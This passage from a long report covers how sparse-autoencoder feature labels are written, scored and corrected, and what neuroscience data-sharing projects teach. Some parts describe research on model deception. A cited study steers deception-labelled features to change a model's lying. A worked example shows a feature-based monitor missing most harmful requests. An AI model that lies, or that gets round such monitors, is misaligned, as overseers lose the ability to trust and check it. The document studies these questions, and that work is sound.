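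Sampling from the whole range doesn't always help. For another feature, the strongest excerpts produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. The wider sample produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing.

More recent work often combines the strongest excerpts with excerpts from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the range. One model wrote the labels and another tested them, then they swapped roles. The tests also included excerpts that activate a similar feature but not the labeled one, which are harder to reject than random text.

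### High scores can hide missed texts

A feature with an accurate label can still be inactive on much of the text the label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asked it for 10 new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

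They applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared some of the failures with the original excerpts without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real activating excerpts.

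Only 6% of the high-scoring features had this problem, but the researchers had already excluded about four-fifths of the dictionary's features because they were too rare or weren't reliably active on shortened excerpts. The remaining features were probably simpler than average. The researchers also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger.

Ordinary scoring misses these failures because it uses random inactive excerpts. Suppose one excerpt in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and a feature labelled "harmful requests" is active on only a fifth of those excerpts. A random sample of 100 inactive excerpts would include a missed request only about 8% of the time. The label could get a nearly perfect score even though a monitor built on the feature would miss four out of five harmful requests.

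### The same meaning in another language

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels for features of Gemma 3 27B. It used Serbian because the language has two alphabets, and software can convert text from one to the other without changing a word. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, along with reworded versions that native speakers had checked.

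Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, and whose labels described a topic rather than a surface pattern. If a label such as "Olympic athletes" is right, the feature should also be active on the Serbian sentence. The table shows how often features were inactive:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
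|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The "Olympic athletes" feature in layer 40, for example, missed a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when the sentence was written in Cyrillic. Web text in Serbian Cyrillic is scarce, so Karne suspects that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training.

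The English and Russian figures are biased upward because Karne chose features that were already active in those languages. The comparison between the two alphabets is fairer because Karne used neither to select features. Karne also recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature counted as a miss may have been active earlier in the sentence.

Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same results, which suggests that a better labelling model wouldn't fix the problem. The features themselves have gaps, and a useful label would have to mention them, for instance by listing the languages the feature was tested in.

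### What a feature does to the model

Labels normally describe the text on which a feature is active, but some features are easier to understand by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. No simple description of the input explains when it is active, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. A low score can therefore mean that a label describes the feature's input when it should describe the feature's effects.

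*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies features from the weights, without using any text. The test starts from the ten output tokens that each feature promotes most, like those listed on Neuronpedia's feature pages. A feature passes if those tokens are similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. For example, one passing feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B.

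These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each of the three cut-offs at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. If the three measures were independent, only an eighth would pass. A feature can also fail the test and still respond to a clear topic, such as contract law, that no small group of tokens represents.

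Liu and Deng's results on attention are more informative. For each token, the model computes a query, which represents what to look for, and compares it with keys from that token and earlier ones to determine which tokens to read from. A feature can change a query or key without favouring any particular word. When Liu and Deng removed features their method had identified as influencing queries, attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed comparable features. A label based on the text that activates such a feature wouldn't describe its effect on attention.

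A feature's label is also a poor guide to what steering with it will do. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 to repeat some of Anthropic's feature experiments. They could steer the model, but the results depended on the layer, steering strength and context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

### When experts check the labels

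Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built DECODE (also the name of the organisation behind Neuronpedia), a program for finding bad labels. Three experts used it to check 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each labelled by three language models. Each expert made 138 to 168 judgments by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended these to the remaining features. In the experts' results, 45–51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others had no coherent pattern, so rewriting their labels wouldn't help.

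The estimate of about half is rough. One of the researchers, with help from Claude, made a reference set of 233 features to check the results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Automatic scores had a more serious weakness, because a method that relied on them classified 58% of the incoherent features as well explained.

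Combining all three experts' judgments raised the overall score to 0.62, from about 0.4 for each expert paired with their classifier. Almost all of the gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human judgments. Majority voting added a net total of only nine correct answers, though just 33 features had judgments from more than one expert.

Experts also found a problem that can't be seen by checking one label at a time. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label was reasonable, but anyone who used the first feature to find words beginning with "sta" would miss "state", a very common word. Another expert read a summary of the labels before looking at the excerpts, and later had to reverse three decisions. A site where people correct labels should probably show the excerpts first.

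### Community labels and competing versions

Half of the roughly 10,000 explanations from Neuronpedia's labelling game scored higher than GPT-4's, about what we would expect if players and GPT-4 were equally good. A model scored the explanations automatically, so players who learned what kinds of explanation scored highly could have raised their scores without understanding the neuron any better.

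On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, about 130 times as many as the game produced. Language models probably wrote many of these explanations. Experts using DECODE took about 50 seconds to judge whether a feature's labels were adequate. At that speed, one person would need about nine years of full-time work to check all 1.3 million explanations.

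A feature can have several labels, and they don't always match. Neuronpedia lists two for feature 19238 in layer 15 of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 mini's label is about numeric percentages, especially in finance. GPT-5's is about fixed-rate securities and calculations of their yield and price. "Turnout rose by 4%" is a good sentence for testing the two labels because it contains a percentage but has nothing to do with securities.

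Sometimes two different labels for the same neuron are both right. In the discussion thread *Working on Neuronpedia*, the site's founder considers a neuron that responds to the letter c and to the names of towns near Berlin. One label could cover both meanings but would become unwieldy if there were four or five, while separate labels would need a voting system that lets people choose more than one. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes an automatic method that groups a neuron's excerpts by meaning, labels each group, and revises the labels after testing them against the neuron's activations. These labels matched the activations significantly better than labels written in a single attempt.

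Labels also change when better models become available. In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced many Gemma Scope labels using a new prompt designed for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Gemma 2 2B, the update covered only layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. Someone counting the labels that mention chemistry in each layer might therefore find a difference between layers 16 and 17 that comes from the labelling method. Researchers who quoted an old label in a paper also need a way to find its original wording.

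### How a wrong label spreads

Researchers often use labels to decide which features to study. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) searched Gemma Scope labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation", then tested whether changing the features affected a model's lying. Only a few changes had any effect. One was turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which made the model produce guilty admissions that resembled public apologies. A keyword search for deception would have missed that feature. The mostly negative result could mean that Gemma Scope's features are of little use for controlling lies, or that the labels led the researchers to the wrong ones.

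*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) also depends on labelled features. The researchers used Goodfire's service to find features of Llama 3.3 70B related to deception and roleplay, and tested whether changing them affected the model's claims to be conscious. They also tested the same changes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures truthfulness. The results give evidence about the features' effects that doesn't depend on the labels. Goodfire has since withdrawn the service, and Neuronpedia has generated new labels for the same dictionary, so readers who look up the features may find different descriptions.

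Labels can also become training data. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a model that writes feature labels and was first trained on Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote. The model therefore starts by learning to imitate those labels, including the wrong ones, though a later training stage uses feature activations as feedback and may remove some of the errors.

One Neuronpedia entry shows how a wrong label could spread by all of these routes. Feature 60570 in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "words related to deception or inadequacy in performance". GPT-4o mini wrote the label at the request of a bot, and the page shows neither a score nor a date. The output tokens the feature most promotes include "Janeiro" and "proverb", which don't support the label, although the effects are tiny and such lists are often uninformative. If the label is wrong, a researcher who searches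 for "deception" could still steer the feature and publish the result as a finding about deception. Other papers might cite the finding, and a labelling model might be trained on the label. Correcting the label on Neuronpedia wouldn't correct the papers or the model.

### How FlyWire corrects its labels

Neuroscientists have had more success with community labels in FlyWire, a project that maps the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and their connections. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a 2023 preprint, community members had contributed 91,649 labels for 59,548 neurons, and many contributors were experts on particular brain regions. Labeling continued on Codex, a public website where anyone can search the labels and propose new ones.

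Volunteers began with simpler work. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* reports that FlyWire invited the 100 best players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons. They spent three months correcting the shapes of neurons in one of the fly's optic lobes. The project then encouraged them to label cells, but only when they felt confident. They had a visual guide from the published literature and at first chose only a broad family for each cell. Laboratory members had located every neuron of one well-known type and used these neurons to map the region's layers, which later helped volunteers identify other types.

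FlyWire's researchers could also compare cells with independent examples, because most types of fly neuron occur on both sides of the brain and in other flies. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports similarity scores between neurons on the left and right, and between FlyWire and an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Matches with that map provided types for 26,150 neurons, but many of the types proposed in the earlier map couldn't yet be found in FlyWire and needed to be re-examined.

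Researchers need labels to improve over time, but they also need a fixed version to cite. FlyWire, an atlas of the fruit fly brain, provides both. Its current labels are in a database called the Connectome Annotation Versioning Engine, and its researchers also put a fixed copy on GitHub. Tables published with *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* include coordinates for each neuron, so people can find the right cell even if its identification number changes. A feature's direction could similarly help people find the right feature if its number changes.

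*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how a later project labeled neurons in a combined map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. The project's members first agreed on a hierarchy of terms, from broad classes such as "sensory" down to individual cell types. Contributors then sent labels to the database through a Slack bot, and the team updated the labels as it corrected the neurons' shapes. When a label refers to a matching neuron in another map, it includes that map's version number.

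Feature labels would be harder to correct in this way. Researchers can usually find a neuron's match in a second fly, but a second SAE often has no match for a feature. Interpretability researchers also have no established list of types for volunteers to choose from. Neuronpedia already had more than 500 times as many labels as FlyWire's community had contributed by 2023, so people can check only a small share of them.

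### What a label record needs

Neuronpedia already records the labelling method and the model, and lets readers vote and comment. But its page for a method based on OpenAI's code describes the settings as "Default prompts from the main branch". The main branch is the current version of the code, so the prompt behind an old label may no longer be there. A more complete record would include:

| Field | Contents | Why it matters |
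|---|---|---|
| Author | A person, or the exact model and whoever ran it | Users can find other labels from a source that made mistakes |
| Prompt and excerpts | The full prompt and the rule for choosing excerpts | Others can see whether the label describes only the strongest examples |
| Score | The method, the scoring model and the test texts | A score from easy tests doesn't pass for one from hard tests |
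| Tested range | Languages and types of text, with miss rates | Users know where the feature may fail |
| Date and version | A permanent address for each wording | Papers can cite a label that later changes |
| Disputes | Counterexamples, replies and the current status | Users see that there is a problem before they rely on the label |

Disputes about features should be easier to settle than disputes about cell types. Someone who doubts a label can submit a sentence that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, or one that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label. Anyone with access to the model can run the sentence and check. Every download should show which labels are disputed, so that a program searching for "deception" can skip them.

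People could start by checking the labels that papers cite. At the speed of the DECODE experts, three people could each check the same 1,000 features in about 14 hours.

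## What did neuroscience gain from sharing recordings, and what did it cost?

The first project to share functional brain scans began in 2000 and met "vigorous social resistance", according to Milham, Craddock and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the impact of shared brain imaging data*. Neuroscientists have since shared recordings of brain activity in ways ranging from one large, standardized survey to a website that accepts any file. Their experience gives some idea of which recordings other people use and what it costs to keep them available.

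### One survey of the mouse visual system

The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organization in Seattle, set up the Allen Brain Observatory to record neurons in awake mice under standard conditions. In *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, de Vries, Siegle and Koch (2023) review how the data were used. All three work at the institute, so they are judging their own project.

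The institute used two recording methods for the observatory. In two-photon calcium imaging, neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope films them. The institute recorded more than 63,000 neurons this way, in six areas of the cortex. Neuropixels are thin silicon probes that pick up the electrical spikes of many neurons at once. The institute used them to record over 40,000 units (signals that software attributes to single neurons) from the same six areas and several deeper regions. The mice saw striped patterns called gratings, as well as photographs and film clips. They had no task, but they could run on a spinning disk.

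In much of the classic research on vision, experimenters adjusted pictures by hand to suit individual neurons, usually in one brain area at a time. Because they chose the pictures with a particular question in mind, their recordings can be a poor test of a theory about the whole visual system. For the observatory, the institute therefore showed mice a wide range of pictures and recorded neurons in many areas, without setting out to test a particular hypothesis. It took the idea from astronomy, where many people use the same surveys of the sky. A neuron's response to the same picture can change from moment to moment, even when the mouse seems calm, so the survey needed many repetitions and many animals.

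The institute released the first imaging data in July 2016 and the Neuropixels data in October 2019, both before it published its own analyses. Open data had been one of its core principles from the start. Early release was probably also easier because the institute hadn't collected the data to test a single hypothesis, so it had less reason to fear being scooped with its own data. Milham and colleagues list that fear among the common reasons for not sharing.

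Each file covers one session with one mouse and contains the activity of every neuron, the times each picture appeared, and the mouse's running speed and pupil size. The raw recordings are much larger, about 1.2 terabytes for a single Neuropixels session, and the institute put them in public cloud storage for people who develop processing software. It also built a website with summary plots for every neuron in the imaging survey. It later gave up on such websites because they were expensive to develop and most users preferred to work with the data directly.

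### What other groups did with it

By the end of 2022, de Vries and colleagues had counted 104 publications and preprints with new analyses of the two datasets. The first authors came from 50 institutions. Some papers reported discoveries, while others tested methods or compared the data with new experiments.

Fritsche and colleagues used recordings of 2,365 neurons from the Neuropixels survey to study adaptation, in which a neuron responds less to something the animal has just seen. They found that after a mouse had seen a grating at one angle, responses to that angle stayed weaker in all six visual areas of the cortex for up to eight trials, or 22 seconds, even though other gratings had appeared in between. In two visual areas of the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain, responses recovered after one or two trials. The institute hadn't planned to study long-term adaptation, but its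 repeated gratings happened to suit the question.

Some recordings were useful by accident. The probes aimed at the visual cortex and thalamus also passed through the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and at least three publications used the signals recorded there. In one, Purandare and Mehta found hippocampal neurons that responded to particular moments in a film clip. These responses disappeared when the frames were shuffled, while responses in the visual cortex persisted.

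The raw data mattered most for testing methods. A Neuropixels probe measures voltages, and a program called a spike sorter infers which neuron produced each spike. Buccino and colleagues ran six spike sorters on the observatory's recordings. In one session, more than 1,000 units (putative neurons) appeared in only one program's output, while at least five programs agreed on 73. On simulated recordings, where the researchers knew the right answer, the units with little agreement were mainly false. The unmatched features in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs are harder to dismiss as false, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

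Stringer and colleagues used the survey to check their own experiment. They had imaged up to 50,000 neurons at once and found they could use the activity to distinguish gratings whose angles differed by less than 0.4 degrees, about 100 times better than mice do in behavioural tests. Because they had used only calcium imaging, the result could have been an artefact of that method. The observatory's Neuropixels data made that less likely by showing almost the same variation from one trial to the next. Their preprint came out less than a month after the Neuropixels release.

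The institute interviewed eight scientists who had published papers based on the data. They commonly reported slow downloads, unclear processing steps and a new file format that was incompatible with older versions of the institute's software. Contacting the institute's scientists usually solved the problem. The observatory's success therefore depended partly on having staff available to answer questions, as well as on the quality of the files.

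### A website that accepted any format

CRCNS, a data-sharing website for computational neuroscience, took nearly the opposite approach. A single laboratory launched it in 2008, and contributors could use any format. De Vries and colleagues found 150 datasets there and examined the 111 publications and preprints that the site listed as based on its data. Only 28 datasets had any documented reuse, and just four had more than ten documented reuses.

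They made this count because of a dispute during peer review, which eLife published with the paper. The reviewing editor, Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, thought the draft undervalued CRCNS. By 2019 the site had contributed to more than 100 journal articles and 25 preprints, and Meister thought this matched or exceeded the observatory's impact, though over a longer period. Small laboratories had supplied all the data without a common format, so he concluded that formats had apparently not been a major obstacle.

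Meister also objected to the idea that using shared data should take no work. In response to a complaint in the draft about the time scientists lose on "obscure data formats", Meister replied that experimenters put considerable time into making sense of nature, and that people who analyse someone else's recordings should expect to make some effort too, since nobody collected the data with their needs in mind.

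In their reply, de Vries and colleagues pointed out that 122 of the 150 CRCNS datasets had no documented reuse. They said they didn't know why, but thought the lack of standards had probably contributed. They expected standards to help contributors as well as users, because better tools would reduce the work of preparing data. Scientists could then spend their effort deciding whether a dataset suits their question.

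Meister had also asked whether the institute had come across inappropriate reuse. It had found no examples, though some colleagues gave the possibility of such reuse as a major reason for not sharing their own data.

### Did the missing standard matter?

Both sides can be right about CRCNS, since a site can contribute to many papers while most of its datasets go unused. To see whether a standard would have helped, we can look at OpenNeuro, a brain imaging archive at Stanford that accepts only datasets that pass an automatic check against BIDS, a common standard for organizing such data. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data*, by Markiewicz, Gorgolewski and colleagues, reports the archive's reuse figures.

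| Collection | Format | Datasets | With documented reuse | Papers and preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRCNS | Any | 150 | 28 (19%) | 111 |
| OpenNeuro, 2021 | BIDS required | 604 | 111 (18%) | 165 |
| Allen Brain Observatory, 2022 | Neurodata Without Borders | 2 | 2 | 104 |

The percentages for CRCNS and OpenNeuro are almost the same. If the lack of a standard were the main reason people ignored most CRCNS datasets, OpenNeuro should have done much better. But OpenNeuro opened only in 2017 and was growing steadily, so many of its datasets had not been public for long. Markiewicz and colleagues also searched only for papers that mentioned OpenNeuro by name, so they missed papers that used the same data through its predecessor, OpenfMRI. Brain scans and recordings of single neurons also have different users.

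The observatory's figures can't settle the question either. Its files follow a standard, but the datasets are also unusually large and come with detailed documentation, dedicated software, tutorials and a summer workshop. They might have been just as popular in any other readable format. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, describes benefits of common standards for specialized archives such as OpenNeuro, but also cites a study by Quarati and Raffaghelli that found no association between the quality of a dataset's description and how much people used it.

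An experiment would be more convincing. Someone could convert a random half of the neglected CRCNS datasets to a standard format, leave the other half alone, and count the papers that use each half over the next few years.

Papers that use shared recordings are hard to count. Researchers use one shared dataset, cai-1, to test software that infers spikes from calcium imaging. Google Scholar tracked only five citations to it, but de Vries and colleagues estimate that more than 100 papers have used it. Many of those cite the original experiment or CRCNS instead, and some cite no source. The institute now regrets not giving its own releases permanent identifiers, though these wouldn't have fully solved the problem because authors often leave them out.

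Records of data reuse are incomplete in other fields too. According to *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, has nearly 2 billion citation links, only a few hundred thousand of which are tagged as dataset citations. Earlier studies based on citations had implied a reuse rate of 9–16%, and some of those citations weren't for reuse. A low citation count is therefore weak evidence that nobody used a dataset.

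### What seven archives cost

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports seven neuroscience archives through its BRAIN Initiative. *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem*, by Iyer, Maxson Jones and colleagues, lists the support each archive had received by 6 June 2024, which totals about $47.4 million. The last column below shows each archive's support per public dataset.

| Archive | Main contents | NIH support | Public datasets | Support per dataset |
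|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Image Library | Microscope images | $6.8 million | 8,418 | $800 |
| BossDB | Electron microscopy and X-ray images | $5.1 million | 50 | $103,000 |
| DABI | Recordings from inside the human brain | $6.2 million | 110 | $56,000 |
| DANDI | Recordings of neurons | $8.3 million | 640 | $13,000 |
| NEMAR | Electrical and magnetic recordings, such as EEG | $4.5 million | 297 | $15,000 |
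| NeMO | Genetic data | $9.3 million | 49 | $191,000 |
| OpenNeuro | Brain scans | $7.3 million | 1,076 | $6,700 |

The archives divide up their data differently, which mostly explains why NeMO appears to cost more than 200 times as much per dataset as the Brain Image Library. Some archives publish no count of datasets, so Iyer and colleagues used the nearest alternative, such as the number of projects. BossDB can store and analyse several petabytes at once, so one of its datasets may be larger than hundreds in another archive combined. NEMAR's datasets are copies of data in OpenNeuro, so the table counts them twice.

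The table also leaves out some of the money and work that sharing requires. Amazon provides free storage for public data in BossDB, DANDI and OpenNeuro. Laboratories have to prepare their own data, and in a 2022 survey, BRAIN Initiative investigators named time and cost among the main barriers to sharing. Funders can require researchers to share, but *The quest to share data* (2025) warns that those who do only the minimum to comply often produce data that others can barely use.

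The cost per year is more useful than the total to someone planning a new archive. Each archive has received an average of roughly $0.9 million to $1.7 million a year since its first grant, even though the archives hold very different things. Much of this pays for people who check data, maintain software, respond to security threats and help users. One archive manager told Iyer and colleagues that the work is "like rebuilding a raft as you're floating on it". NDIF's $9 million grant is larger than the total support for any of these archives except NeMO.

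Long-term funding for shared repositories is hard to secure. Most research grants favour new projects over maintenance, and Markiewicz and colleagues describe the usual three-year funding period as a major challenge. The BRAIN Initiative offered renewable five-year grants, but it had a large budget cut in 2024. Charging users would shut out poorer institutions, and even people who can afford to pay may refuse if they can find similar data for free. Data standards need funding too. According to a warning on The Transmitter's *data sharing* page, the main grant for Neurodata Without Borders would end in March 2026, after which the standard might go without maintenance.

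### How shared brain scans "saved" over a billion dollars

The best-known estimate of what neuroscience gained from sharing data comes from Milham and colleagues. They studied the International Neuroimaging Data-sharing Initiative (INDI), a group of projects that share brain scans, which some of the researchers had helped create. They searched for the projects' names and found 1,541 publications that might have used the data. Research assistants checked the text of each one, with two independent reviewers per paper and a third for disagreements, and found that 913 had used it.

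About 90% of these publications came from teams that included no data contributors, so most could not have been written in their present form if only contributors had been able to use the scans. Contributors also gained access to larger samples. In their publications based on ABIDE, an INDI collection of scans for autism research, the median sample was about 140 people larger than the number their own teams had contributed. Papers that used ABIDE appeared in journals of about the same standing as other brain-imaging studies of autism, which should reassure researchers who worry that reused data is harder to publish in well-regarded journals.

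To estimate the savings, the researchers assumed that every paper would otherwise have collected its own data:

savings = sum over all papers of (participants in the paper × cost per participant)

The assumed cost ranged from $1,000 for a simple scan of a healthy volunteer to $5,000–10,000 for an ABIDE participant, who needs a careful clinical assessment. The total was between $893 million and $1.7 billion, and ABIDE accounted for more than half of it.

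ABIDE's share of the estimate is $996 million, or about 99,600 participants across 190 papers at $10,000 per participant. ABIDE's 2012 release contained only 1,112 people, so the estimate counts each of them about 90 times. Scanning them all once would have cost between $5.6 million and $11.1 million. The estimate also implies an average of more than 500 participants per paper, which few of the 190 teams could have recruited. Without ABIDE, most would probably have done a smaller study or worked on something else.

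The result depends heavily on how many teams would have collected new data. If teams had done so for one paper in twenty, at the same average costs, the savings would fall to between $45 million and $85 million, still a good return on only about 10 terabytes of data. The calculation also omits the value of studies that nobody would have attempted without shared data, so it could err in either direction.

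Markiewicz and colleagues applied the same approach to OpenNeuro. The 165 publications they found would have required more than 21,000 participant visits, worth nearly $21 million at $1,000 each. That is about $127,000 per publication, compared with at least $978,000 for INDI. INDI's figure is higher mostly because its samples were larger and its assumed costs per person were higher, so the difference doesn't mean that its data were more useful.

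### Is reuse growing?

The archives have grown. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* reports that DANDI now holds about 885 terabytes in more than 800 datasets, and that its total downloads passed 8 petabytes in 2025. That is about nine times the archive's size. But download volume doesn't measure how much researchers learn, because one person may download a large file several times, and reading a small part of a file online may teach someone more than copying the whole archive.

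*Neuroscience's open-data revolution is just getting started*, a 2025 essay by Benjamin Dichter in The Transmitter, says that comparatively few researchers take advantage of open datasets, despite the download figures. Dichter blames a lack of awareness, technical difficulties and a culture that values new data over old. His company has a financial stake in the success of DANDI and Neurodata Without Borders, which makes the admission more credible.

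Dichter's main success story is Jordan Farrell, who was studying two kinds of electrical event in the hippocampus when the pandemic closed laboratories. Farrell turned to recordings from the Allen Institute and University College London, and added targeted experiments once restrictions eased. The results linked one kind of event to planning and the other to observing the surroundings.

Recent studies in other areas also find that people use a small part of the available data. *EEG biomarkers for neurodegenerative diseases* reviews 226 studies, of which 63 used public recordings and 23 used data from OpenNeuro. Many relied on the same few datasets. *Pennsieve* describes a neuroscience platform whose 271 public datasets have been downloaded 10,432 times since 2023, an average of 38 each, but a few datasets received a disproportionate share.

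A common format hasn't removed the technical difficulties. Every neurophysiology dataset on DANDI follows Neurodata Without Borders, yet many researchers still don't know how to access the data or find what is relevant to them, according to *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* (Magland, Ly and colleagues, 2025). The team built a chat assistant that helps users explore datasets, and a program that inspects a dataset and writes an introductory notebook with working code and plots. Specialists judged the program's notebooks for 12 datasets generally accurate.

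Tools like these could change the dispute between Meister and the institute. If a language model can take a few minutes to write code that reads an unfamiliar file, users lose less time when contributors choose their own formats. But a model can't recover a recording setting that the contributor never wrote down, so contributors still need to describe their data well, even if strict file formats matter less.

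### What carries over to language models

Sharing activations from open models wouldn't bring such large savings. With fast software, repeating Goodfire's Kimi K2 recording would cost less than the estimate for a single ABIDE participant. Researchers who need different text or another layer can also run the model again, whereas Fritsche's group could only use recordings of what the institute had shown its mice. Lucky finds like those in the hippocampus are therefore a weak reason to store every layer of an open model. They would be a better reason for a developer releasing activations from a closed model to include extra layers, because outsiders couldn't record the missing ones themselves.

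Dictionaries are more like brain recordings in this respect, since few groups could afford to train a large set. Even so, a hundred papers that use one dictionary haven't saved a hundred training runs. INDI's billion-dollar figure assumes that each paper saves a new round of data collection, and the same assumption would overstate the savings from sharing dictionaries.

Independent confirmation also works differently for language models. The observatory's similar results were informative to Stringer's group because they came from other mice and another recording method. If two groups record the same activations from the same model, agreement mainly shows that their software works. They need a second model to check whether a finding holds for language models more generally, and a dictionary trained from another seed to check a finding about features.

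Neuroscientists sometimes have to go back to the laboratory to find out what causes a pattern in shared data. Schneider and colleagues used the observatory's recordings to study synchronized rhythms in the visual thalamus and cortex. The data supported their idea that the cortex inherits the rhythm from its inputs, but to test it further, they had to make new recordings with the cortex silenced. As they had predicted, silencing the cortex didn't change the synchrony. With an open model, researchers can run this kind of test themselves or through NDIF.

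The case for sharing test data also applies well to interpretability. Buccino's comparison was possible because the institute had published raw voltages, although many users wanted only the processed spikes. Similarly, someone designing a new kind of dictionary needs raw activations, while someone studying a feature may need only its activation strengths and text excerpts. If each shared test set of activations had a permanent identifier and a recommended citation, its maintainers would also be more likely to find out who used it.

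Reuse of shared activations will probably be concentrated in a few datasets too, since this happened at CRCNS, OpenNeuro and Pennsieve under quite different rules. This matters more for activations because they take up more space. INDI shared over 15,000 datasets in about 10 terabytes, less than a third of the size of Goodfire's single recording. Thousands of neglected brain scans cost very little to store, but a neglected petabyte of activations would cost more than $20,000 a month at Amazon's list prices.

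## How did neuroscience laboratories come to use common data formats?

OpenNeuro requires datasets to follow the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS). This rule may not have increased reuse of the data, but the team behind the archive also wanted a standard because it couldn't afford enough curators. Its earlier archive, OpenfMRI, arranged files in its own way but had no formal description of the scheme. A curator had to rearrange each dataset with help from the researchers who submitted it. The only way to check the result was to run the archive's analysis software and see whether it finished. *The past, present, and future of the brain imaging data structure (BIDS)* (Poldrack, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took a lot of staff time and greatly limited how much data the archive could accept.

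The team decided that data owners should do this work themselves. The owners therefore needed written rules and a program that could check their files without a curator.

### BIDS: rules for folders and file names

About twenty researchers began planning BIDS at a meeting in January 2015, some of them remotely. By September they had circulated a draft, 22 example datasets and an early version of the checking program, and they published the standard in June 2016. Part of a dataset from an invented experiment, in which people look at pictures of faces, might look like this:

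| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| participants.tsv | One row per person, with age and sex |
| sub-01/anat/sub-01_T1w.nii.gz | A detailed image of the first person's brain |
| sub-01/func/sub-01_task-faces_bold.nii.gz | The series of scans made while that person looked at faces |
| sub-01/func/sub-01_task-faces_bold.json | Scanner settings, including "RepetitionTime": 2.0 |
| sub-01/func/sub-01_task-faces_events.tsv | The time at which each face appeared |

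BIDS stores images in NIfTI, a format that nearly all major MRI software could already read, and its other files are plain text. The repetition time is the interval between one brain scan and the next. In The Transmitter's *Simply making data publicly available isn't enough*, Russell Poldrack explains that researchers also call it "TR" or "RT", and that some give it in milliseconds. BIDS allows only one name and one unit for it, so a program can read the setting from any compliant dataset.

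If the settings file uses "TR" as the field name, the BIDS validator reports that "RepetitionTime" is missing, and the researcher can correct it without contacting the archive. The validator can't detect when someone has entered the wrong age for a participant.

The designers of BIDS tried to cover most common cases and accepted that some unusual experiments wouldn't fit. They turned down requests to allow a second image format, MINC. Poldrack and colleagues consider MINC technically superior to NIfTI, but every program would have had to support both. The designers also dropped "Open" from the original name so that laboratories would see BIDS as useful for data they never planned to share.

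Anyone can propose an extension to BIDS. Each proposal gets a number, a team of leaders and a document on which anyone can comment. The first new kind of recording to go through this process was magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. A working group met in October 2016 and surveyed researchers the following July. Of the 78 who replied, 97% were willing to try a BIDS format. The extension became part of the standard in April 2018. By December 2023, BIDS had added eleven extensions.

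Processed data was harder to standardize because researchers can process a scan in almost unlimited ways, and specialists in different methods disagreed about what a description of the results should include. Discussions began in 2017, but the basic rules did not come out until June 2020.

BIDS also nearly lost direction when Chris Gorgolewski, who had led the project from the start, left academia in March 2019. Contributors argued about who should make decisions, then elected a steering group that October. The maintainers had also written the rules twice, in English for people and in JavaScript for the validator, and had to keep the two versions consistent by hand. They later put the rules into a single machine-readable schema, which now supplies both the validator and parts of the written standard. Poldrack and colleagues think they should have done this earlier.

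### NWB: one file for a whole experiment

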